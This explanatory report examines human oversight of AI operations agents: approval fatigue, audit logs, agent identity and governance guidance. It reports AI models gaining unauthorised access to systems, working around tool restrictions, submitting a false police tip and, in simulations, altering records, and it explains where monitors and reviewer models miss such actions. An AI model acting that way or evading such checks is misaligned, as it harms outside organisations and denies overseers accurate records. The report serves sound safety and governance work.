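Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people who mostly watch a machine are poorly prepared to correct it. The paper argues from earlier studies, mainly of industrial plants and aircraft, and reports no experiment of its own. Some of those studies found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write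 down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

The approver's job also contains a contradiction. Designers automate a decision because software makes it better than a person can, and then ask a person to check it. If the software weighs more factors, and faster, than the person can follow, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

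Taking over from an automated system is even harder than approving its actions. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer woken by an alert at 2 a.m. doesn't have that time. People usually take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, but their skills have faded because the machine has been doing the routine work. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that later supervisors would never have run the plant by hand, as the first ones had.

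In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) propose a framework for deciding which parts of a job to automate. They separate gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different degree. They want designers to judge each choice first by its effects on people, including their workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills. This too is a framework and not an empirical test, but it helps explain how a read-only investigator could cause trouble, since the engineer still makes the decision but bases it on evidence that the agent gathered and interpreted.

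Experiments have since measured automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Approval prompts also make it easier to agree, since one click allows an action and refusing it usually means more work.

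People do not simply obey AI, however. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. Both groups switched to a wrong AI answer in fewer than 10% of cases. The experiment covered only this kind of mistake, not failures to notice something the AI left out. Noticing such omissions is a large part of an approver's job.

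In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent and recorded their gaze, heart activity and use of the interface. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects and were still highly confident. Many had done some checking, but their checks were too general to expose the defect, or they saw evidence of it and misread it. An engineer can therefore spend time reviewing code and feel careful without testing the part that is defective.

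The evidence on skill loss is weaker. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which students with coding agents did better at first on their tasks but understood the code less well. Those students were learning a skill, so the study is not direct evidence that people lose skills they already have. Malik lists skill loss among engineers' worries about automation, and conference slides that USENIX published in 2026 assert that it has already happened to senior engineers. Neither source measures how fast experienced operators lose diagnostic skill.

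### How people supervise agents today

Most of the current figures come from software development, where agents are most common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and intervening, though it notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

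Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as the developer's decision, but these users changed it themselves by turning approvals off. A designer who wants to keep approval in place has to stop users from turning it off or make it bearable.

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures for human involvement are probably too high, because the model that made the judgements had limited context and sometimes wrongly classified calls as having a person involved.

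Human involvement in approvals may be very slight. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates alone do not show carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

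To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the requests pile up. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers responsible for a live service might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Even so, engineers would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on their approval.

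*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents of real damage. In 80 of them, the agent had automatic approval, which some users turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

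Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among those who reviewed code less carefully, but the difference is too small to count as evidence that the two habits go together. An action such as deleting a database may leave no trace in the code, so even a thorough code review could miss it.

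Warnings about risk do not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more problems. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely when an agent asked for approval. These findings rely on developers' own accounts of their habits, and the survey can't show cause and effect.

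### The Kiro triage agent

An AWS team has divided the work so that its engineers make few decisions, each based on a full investigation. The team runs the service that connects users of Kiro, the coding agent from the Cost Explorer dispute, to AI models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes what happens when one of the team's alarms goes off.

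At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that a model's responses were stopping partway through. Software opened a ticket and started an agent session. The agent queried logs and measurements, identified the affected customers, and tested competing explanations. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it posted a brief with its diagnosis and a recommended next step. A bug and a shortage of capacity both remained possible causes. The engineer on call read the brief, decided whether to escalate the problem or treat it as a bug, and replied with one sentence.

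Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data. Its credentials for the team's AWS accounts are read-only. Each claim in a brief links to the query behind it, and the agent logs every step. For difficult judgements, the agent asks models from three companies the same question and collects more evidence if their answers differ.

Review also takes much less staff time here. The agent does about 250 investigations a month, so at ten minutes each, reviewing them takes just under 42 hours a month, compared with 500 hours a day in Malik's network.

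The arrangement still depends on engineers opening the links. A brief that rules out every alternative is persuasive, and an engineer reading it at 2:46 in the morning may be tempted to accept it. The agent also learns from the team's corrections and applies them in later sessions. Somarouthu admits that the software that captures these lessons once accepted whatever text was waiting. A false lesson could cause the same error in many investigations, and each brief would look as well supported as the last. The agent now drafts some repairs as code changes, which a person has to review before they take effect.

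### Repairs and how well they work

The obvious response to fatigue is to ask for approval only when an action is risky. If Malik's engineers reviewed one incident in 20, the load would fall to 25 hours of work a day, or about three shifts. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do think about a request when it is substantial.

Asking people for approval less often does not guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending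 money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions that this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower.

Most people with rules had chosen "ask" and then said yes, personally approving 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. The lesson for operators is to settle as much as possible in advance, because asking a person works only if that person pays attention. The payment policy's ban on deleting storage works even when the engineer is tired.

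Better evidence may help people use that attention. A prompt for the payment rollback could begin with the memory graph, the time of the release and the exact change, and show the agent's recommendation only after the engineer has picked a likely cause. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes in code were less likely to approve changes to infrastructure or production settings without question, though these developers may just be more careful in general. The approver also needs to know what the agent has already done, because a request that is harmless on its own can complete a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a display that links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequence.

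A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to present an agent's work. With a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that mattered. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Saving reviewers' time is worthwhile, but a team that adopts such a display should not assume it needs fewer other safeguards.

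Reviewing a random sample of finished actions takes little effort and lets a team estimate how often its agent goes wrong, but it prevents very little harm. If three of an agent's 3,000 daily actions are harmful and the team reviews 5% of all actions, it will find a harmful one about once a week, after about 20 have occurred. Sampling therefore suits actions that people can reverse, but it is useless as the only check on permanent deletions.

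A team can also spot-check its reviewers by planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did, and blocking the action whatever the reviewer answers. Bainbridge advised against creating artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. A few planted requests that staff know to expect seem worth that risk to find out whether anyone reads the prompts.

The strongest measured results come from using a second model as the reviewer. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. In August 2026 Anthropic made this reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The agent now works nine times longer between interruptions, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode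 in production*.

The software developer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

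The second model's judgement also depends on what it sees. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent cannot persuade it to agree, and hides tool output because it may contain planted instructions. This reviewer can judge whether the user authorised a rollback, but without the tool output it cannot tell whether the memory graph supports one.

*Stories from the Factory Floor* describes how LaunchDarkly, a software company, uses three agents to respond to alerts. The first investigates the alert and proposes a repair. The second checks the evidence again and can rewrite or reject the plan. The third prepares the code change and asks the engineer on call to review it. The second agent can catch a bad diagnosis, but both it and the first might draw the wrong conclusion from a misleading log. Using models from different companies only partly reduces that risk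 if they all read the same log.

Bainbridge recommends practice to keep operators' skills from fading. They could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training should teach general ways to diagnose problems as well as fixed responses. Engineers on the payment team could each diagnose one incident a week before opening the agent's report, then compare their diagnosis with the agent's. This would also show them where the agent tends to make mistakes.

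Drills use up some of the time that automation saves. Bainbridge suspected that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since they give operators the least practice. It is still unclear how often infrastructure engineers need to practise.

### When approval is a real check

An approval is a real check if the approver has the time, information and skill to recognise a bad request, and the power to refuse it. Suppose the payment agent asks two engineers at different companies to approve rolling back the noon release.

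The first engineer knows the service and has no other incident to deal with. She sees the memory graph, the list of releases and a preview of the change. She notices that nobody has confirmed whether the record format changed, and checks before she answers. If she refuses, the agent leaves the service alone, her team looks for another remedy, and nobody will criticise her for the delay.

The second engineer is handling two other incidents. His prompt shows a service name and a button. He has never diagnosed a memory leak without the agent, and his manager judges him on how quickly he closes incidents. If he does not answer within two minutes, the rollback starts anyway.

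Both engineers click "approve". If the rollback loses orders, the second company can blame the engineer who approved it, but his approval checked nothing because he had no realistic chance of preventing the loss. Bainbridge saw the same unfairness in the monitoring jobs of 1983, which were boring and carried great responsibility but gave people no chance to maintain the skills they needed. Such a company might satisfy the wording of a rule that requires human oversight without making its service any safer.

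The power to refuse also depends on how tools are built. An engineer who rejects one command may soon receive a slightly different one with the same effect, and then another, until someone gives in. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may only have been tired. After a refusal, the payment team could have the broker block every version of the rollback until an engineer reopens the question. The team should also make sure that unanswered requests stay pending and are never treated as approved.

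## Records, identification and disclosure

Limits and approvals apply before an agent acts, but people also have to be able to find out afterwards what it did. If the payment service loses orders, the company needs to trace the loss to a particular agent and to the person who answers for it. An engineer needs to reconstruct why the agent acted, and the team's manager may need to spot a pattern in hundreds of actions that each looked harmless. Customers and regulators cannot see the logs, so they can compare different companies' agents only by what the companies publish.

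### What a record contains

An audit log is enough to trace an action if the agent has its own identity. But if the agent uses an engineer's login, the log shows the engineer's name no matter which of them acted.

To make decisions reconstructable, Zhao and colleagues want a record of the whole investigation, including observations, hypotheses, tool calls, decisions and checks of the outcome. The record should separate facts from inferences, giving the source of each fact, the period it covers and a link to the original data, and stating the uncertainty of each inference. It should also list the evidence for and against each hypothesis, the symptoms it leaves unexplained, and the observation that would best distinguish it from the alternatives. Missing data should be noted too. Otherwise, a well-monitored service can look more suspicious than a poorly monitored one simply because it produces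 more evidence.

At 2:33 in the payment incident, the agent rolled back one copy of the service as a canary. A complete entry for that action might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 47 of this incident, 2:33:05 p.m. | Broker |
| Agent | Payment repair agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Broker |
| Responsible people | The team lead who approved the policy and the engineer on call, both by name | Broker |
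| Observation | Memory on 18 copies rose from 30% at noon to 90% at 2:31; the 2 copies restarted at 2:20 are climbing at the same rate; links to both queries | Agent |
| Hypothesis | The noon release leaks memory; confidence 90% | Agent |
| Alternative | A surge of customers; rejected because customer numbers are normal for the hour | Agent |
| Not known | Whether the queue of payment calls will clear after a rollback | Agent |
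| Tool call | Roll back the payment service in production, 1 copy, from the noon release to the previous one | Broker |
| Permission | Allowed without approval by the rollback rule, policy version 12: release under a day old, record format unchanged, 1 copy | Policy engine |
| Result | 2:34: 1 copy running the previous release | Platform |
| Check | 2:48: memory up 0.4 points, 1 call in 450 failed; canary passed | Monitoring system |

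The result and the check arrive after the action, so the software adds them as new lines without changing the earlier ones. The agent wrote only four of the rows, so if its account were wrong, the others would still show what it requested, which rule allowed the request and what happened next.

The entry should also link to the exact text the model received, since engineers can't reproduce the choice without it. Zhao and colleagues would record the software version that produced each piece of evidence, because log formats change between releases and a new format can look like a change in the service's behaviour. They also want to keep verified outcomes with old diagnoses so that agents don't learn from incorrect ones.

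### Logs that an agent can alter

An agent that can write to its own log can damage it, either by accident, as when a clean-up deletes old files, or to hide something. Anthropic describes simulated cases in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. The evidence from real incidents is more reassuring so far. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and reports that the models never tried to conceal what they had done.

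The usual defence is to have the broker write the log, with credentials the agent does not hold, to storage that accepts only additions. Operators can also make later changes visible by giving every entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's fingerprint, and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code. In practice nobody can find a second text with the same code. If someone changes entry 47, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A person or agent with control of the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the operator has to keep copying the latest one to a separate account.

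The fingerprints protect an entry only after it is written, and they protect a false entry as well as a true one. They can't reveal actions that bypassed the broker and left no entry. To find such actions, the payment team can compare the broker's log with the cloud provider's record of requests. If the provider received 41 requests under the agent's identity and the broker logged 40, the agent can reach the provider without going through the broker.

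### Stated reasons and actual causes

An accurate log of an agent's reasoning can still point to the wrong cause. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the natural explanation that the model believed what it was told.

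Anthropic tested that explanation on one transcript by changing the text to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and took offensive actions anyway. Belief in the simulation therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model in that situation, although someone who read only the original transcript could easily have thought it was.

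Engineers can use the same method on the payment agent. They replay the incident in a test system, replace the rising memory graph with a flat one, and see whether the agent still tries to roll back the release. If it does so as often as before, the graph was not the reason, regardless of the hypothesis recorded in entry 47. This takes several runs of each version, and it works only if the team saved everything the agent saw. It would be too much effort for most routine actions, but it may be the only way to find out what to fix after a deletion that nobody can explain.

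### Identifying an agent to outsiders

A broker can identify which of a company's agents sent a request, but the operator of a website that receives a request from elsewhere may not know that an agent sent it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures: identifiers that show an agent is involved, real-time monitoring of what it does, and logs of its activity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also led by Chan, extended the idea to systems that many companies would share. These systems would link an agent's actions to a person or company and let people report incidents and reverse actions.

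Some of these measures are now partly in use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Seven publish a stable name and a list of network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Twenty-one have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI.

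A signature is stronger evidence of an agent's identity than a name, which anyone can copy. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents to sign its requests. It signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key OpenAI has published.

Companies disagree about whether agents should have to identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues recount that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, a browser agent from the company Perplexity, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity says an assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant". That comparison is weakest when something goes wrong, because a human assistant can be found and questioned.

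A signature identifies the product, but it may not show who is responsible for what the agent does. HubSpot, for example, sells business software that customers use to build their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and customers can't inspect the underlying model. Agents can also call other agents. Feng and colleagues count the calling agent as the "user" of the agent it calls, so the person who started the work may be several steps away. An action can be traced back to that person only if each request carries a record of who asked for it at every step.

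Putting a customer's name on every request would make tracing easy, but it would also let websites track what people do through their agents. An identifier could instead work like a car's number plate, with a public number that only the registrar can link to its owner. The registrar would then know a great deal. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that visibility measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

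The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on identity for agents inside organisations. In a February 2026 concept paper, its cybersecurity centre asked how companies should identify agents, authorise them and link logged actions to them. The centre also proposed a project to try out existing identity standards on agents.

Feng and colleagues propose a more ambitious measure, autonomy certificates. An independent body would issue a certificate describing how an agent behaves, for use by other developers and other agents. Before connecting its agent to a supplier's, the payment company could check the certificate to see whether the supplier's agent consults a person before it acts or merely lets one watch. Certificates are still only a proposal, and they would have to account for users who change the settings. Many experienced users of Claude Code turn approvals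 off, so a certificate describing the agent with approvals on would be wrong in their case.

### Records that nobody read

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the models exploited a basic software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on their own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

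In one of the actions, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October by most accounts, or 8 October by its own. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

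The police also had a record of the tip, but according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's files, marked as spam. Both organisations had held a record of the action for more than two months without knowing what it was. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, so an officer who read the tip could not have traced it.

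Better logging would not have shortened the delay, because nobody was looking for this kind of action. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for violations of those instructions might not have flagged the tip.

In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four intrusions. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious.

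Anthropic published that result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The two findings are compatible, since a search for serious intrusions is unlikely to flag a message sent through a public form. But a clean result, even from a very large search, covers only the kinds of harm people thought to look for.

The delays also matter for how long to keep logs. A company that deleted its transcripts after 60 days would have lost its records of both the January intrusion and the July tip before anyone looked for them.

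Real-time monitoring can shorten the delay or prevent the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier designed to detect when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's tests, its newer tools blocked every case in the October report. That is encouraging, but those cases were already known, and the next one may be different. Anthropic seems to share this doubt, since it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that monitoring works reliably.

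AI monitors can raise more alerts than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, uses published figures from Anthropic to work out how much of the activity of Anthropic's agents people see. AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Software filters and summarises the flags first, so the quality of human review depends mostly on the filter.

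The payment team has far fewer records and can do more with them. Suppose the agent makes its daily maximum of eight restarts every day for two weeks. Each restart is within the rules, so an engineer who reads any single entry will find nothing wrong. Weekly counts of restarts by service would show 112 over the two weeks, which suggests that the agent is treating a symptom. Someone has to look at the counts, but the team doesn't need an AI monitor to do it.

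### What companies publish

The October report is useful partly because so few companies publish anything like it, but it is hard to check. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Those are good reasons, but outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal. In a statement quoted by Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight organisation, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it "just underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification".

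Voluntary reports are also a poor basis for comparing companies. A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never searches, so customers who counted reports would favour the second. Independent access to records would help. The fourth intrusion is a small example, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to show its records to someone else.

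Published descriptions of systems let outsiders compare products without waiting for something to go wrong. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, built the first public database of deployed agents, and found that developers said plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The later index by Staufer and colleagues has fewer agents and more detail, with 45 items of information on each. The gap was still there:

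| Publicly documented feature | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed traces of its actions | 10 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as opposed to its model | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 are blank. Only Claude Code had all eight entries filled in, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had one each. A blank means the researchers found no public information, so the safeguard may still exist. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

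The index has a larger gap for digital infrastructure. It covers general-purpose products that the public can use, but not specialised agents or agents that companies run only internally. It therefore excludes both Google's AI Operator and the agent that triages incidents for Kiro. Outsiders know about such systems mainly from what their owners choose to publish.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much of their AI research is automated, because they fear that companies will hand over review and decisions to agents without governments noticing. One existing scale has six automation levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Anthropic estimates that more than 90% of its research and development work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. It also reports that the share AI "leads" rose from under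 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI publishes a different measure, 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. Nobody can tell from these figures which company has delegated more, so Pistillo and colleagues want a US government task force to write a common standard.

An infrastructure operator could report its work in the same way on the scale from L0 to L4, but the result would depend on what the operator counted. Suppose the payment agent makes 190 restarts on its own in a month and asks a person about 10 larger changes. If the operator counts actions, 95% of the work is autonomous, even though people made every unusual decision. The figure would be more useful if the operator reported it separately for each type of action.

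Full logs will mostly have to stay private. The payment service's logs may contain customers' names and purchases, and its policy would show an attacker which actions run without approval. Such detail can also make the logs risky to keep, so the broker should remove card numbers and passwords before it writes an entry, even if this makes later investigations harder. Independent evaluators can read sensitive records under a confidentiality agreement. For everyone else, the company could publish summary figures that reveal no individual record: how many changes the agent made at each level, how many the team reversed, how many did harm, and how many days passed before someone noticed the harm.

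## Laws and official guidance

Companies decide most of what they publish about their agents, but laws require some companies to report serious failures to the authorities. In the European Union, NIS2 and DORA already require this of many operators of digital infrastructure, whether a person, a script or an agent caused the failure. The EU's AI Act regulates AI directly, but its main requirements take effect only in December 2027 and will probably not cover most operations agents.

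The most detailed texts on agents are only advice. Cyber agencies from five countries published one, and Singapore published another. No regulator can fine a company for ignoring advice, though customers or a court may ask why it did.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced their joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. Six agencies wrote it, because the United States contributed two. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as its Australian edition is called, addresses governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that build, sell or run agents. It sorts the risks into five groups:

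- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires, or an attacker takes over its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure. For example, a system might check an agent's permissions only when it starts and keep relying on the answer.
- **Behaviour:** an agent acts in ways its developers did not intend. If its goal is to keep a system running, it might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
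- **Structure:** connections between agents, tools and outside components spread a fault from one to the next.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which decision or component caused a result.

In practice, a failure can belong to several groups. In one of the agencies' examples, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies list this under behaviour, but narrower permissions would have prevented it, and the missing logs make it harder to find out who was responsible.

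The guidance is inconsistent about where organisations should use agents. The introduction tells them to "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but the conclusion tells them to begin with such tasks and expand gradually. Other parts explain how people should approve high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks would rarely need to take. The stricter sentence may be advice for today and the rest advice for a later stage. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to give an agent more autonomy, but they set no threshold. Under the stricter advice, the payment agent should not be running, because it changes a live service that handles customers' money.

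Until security practices, tests and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In the payment rollback, this favours running the 15-minute canary despite the delay. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a company may be able to simplify or drop the process instead.

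The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

Operators still have to classify most actions themselves, by likely impact, probability of harm and reversibility. Restarting all 20 copies of the payment service looks like a system reset, but restarting two may not. The agencies also want operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, but admit that the resulting logs can be so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find.

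### Singapore's framework

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the agents or buy them. Singapore announced it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). IMDA revised the framework in May after hearing from more than 60 companies.

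The framework has four areas. The first, "assess and bound the risks upfront", covers choosing suitable tasks and limiting the agent's tools, permissions and autonomy. The second, "make humans meaningfully accountable", covers who is responsible for what, inside the company and among its suppliers, and how people supervise the agent. In the third, "implement technical controls and processes", IMDA asks for tests before deployment, a gradual rollout and continuous monitoring. The last, "enable end-user responsibility", covers telling users what the agent can do and training them, including in the skills they would need if it stopped working.

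IMDA writes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". This is consistent with Malik's network, which would need 500 hours of review a day at ten minutes an incident. IMDA instead asks organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's action. These cover high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as permanent deletions and payments, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users may add their own checkpoints. Automated monitoring covers the rest and alerts a person when something looks wrong.

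IMDA also wants organisations to audit the people who approve agents' proposals. It suggests tracking how often they reject or change proposals and how quickly they answer, because few rejections and very fast answers may mean nobody is reading the requests. Both measures are easy to track, but neither is conclusive, since an approver may reject few requests because the agent is very good.

IMDA recommends refusing an action if the approval system fails or no approver can be reached. A company that lets a rollback start automatically when no one answers within two minutes goes against this recommendation.

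One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company might draw these lines in IT operations. Dayos, which sells business automation, replaced its own ticketing system with an agent. It first scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
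| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks or so |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to accounting categories | The agent diagnoses and proposes; an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

Dayos is more cautious than the payment team, whose agent may roll back a release in production without asking. But Dayos puts access requests in its easiest category and treats them as fully reversible, although withdrawing access does not undo what someone has already read. Dayos supplied this account itself, and reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate.

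### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, from deployers, which use one. A cloud company that builds an agent for its own operations can be both. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the scope article, under which providers outside the EU must also comply if they put systems on the EU market.

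Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, such as cloud services, data centres and DNS. Whether an operations agent is high-risk therefore depends largely on what counts as a "safety component".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote that definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of automation, service efficiency or performance optimisation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. According to the preamble, the provider determines a system's intended purpose, so classification begins with the company's own description of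 its product.

The preamble to the 2024 Act gives systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component. By contrast, the payment agent, which automates repairs to a shop's checkout, is almost certainly not high-risk, because its failure would cost money but would hardly endanger anyone.

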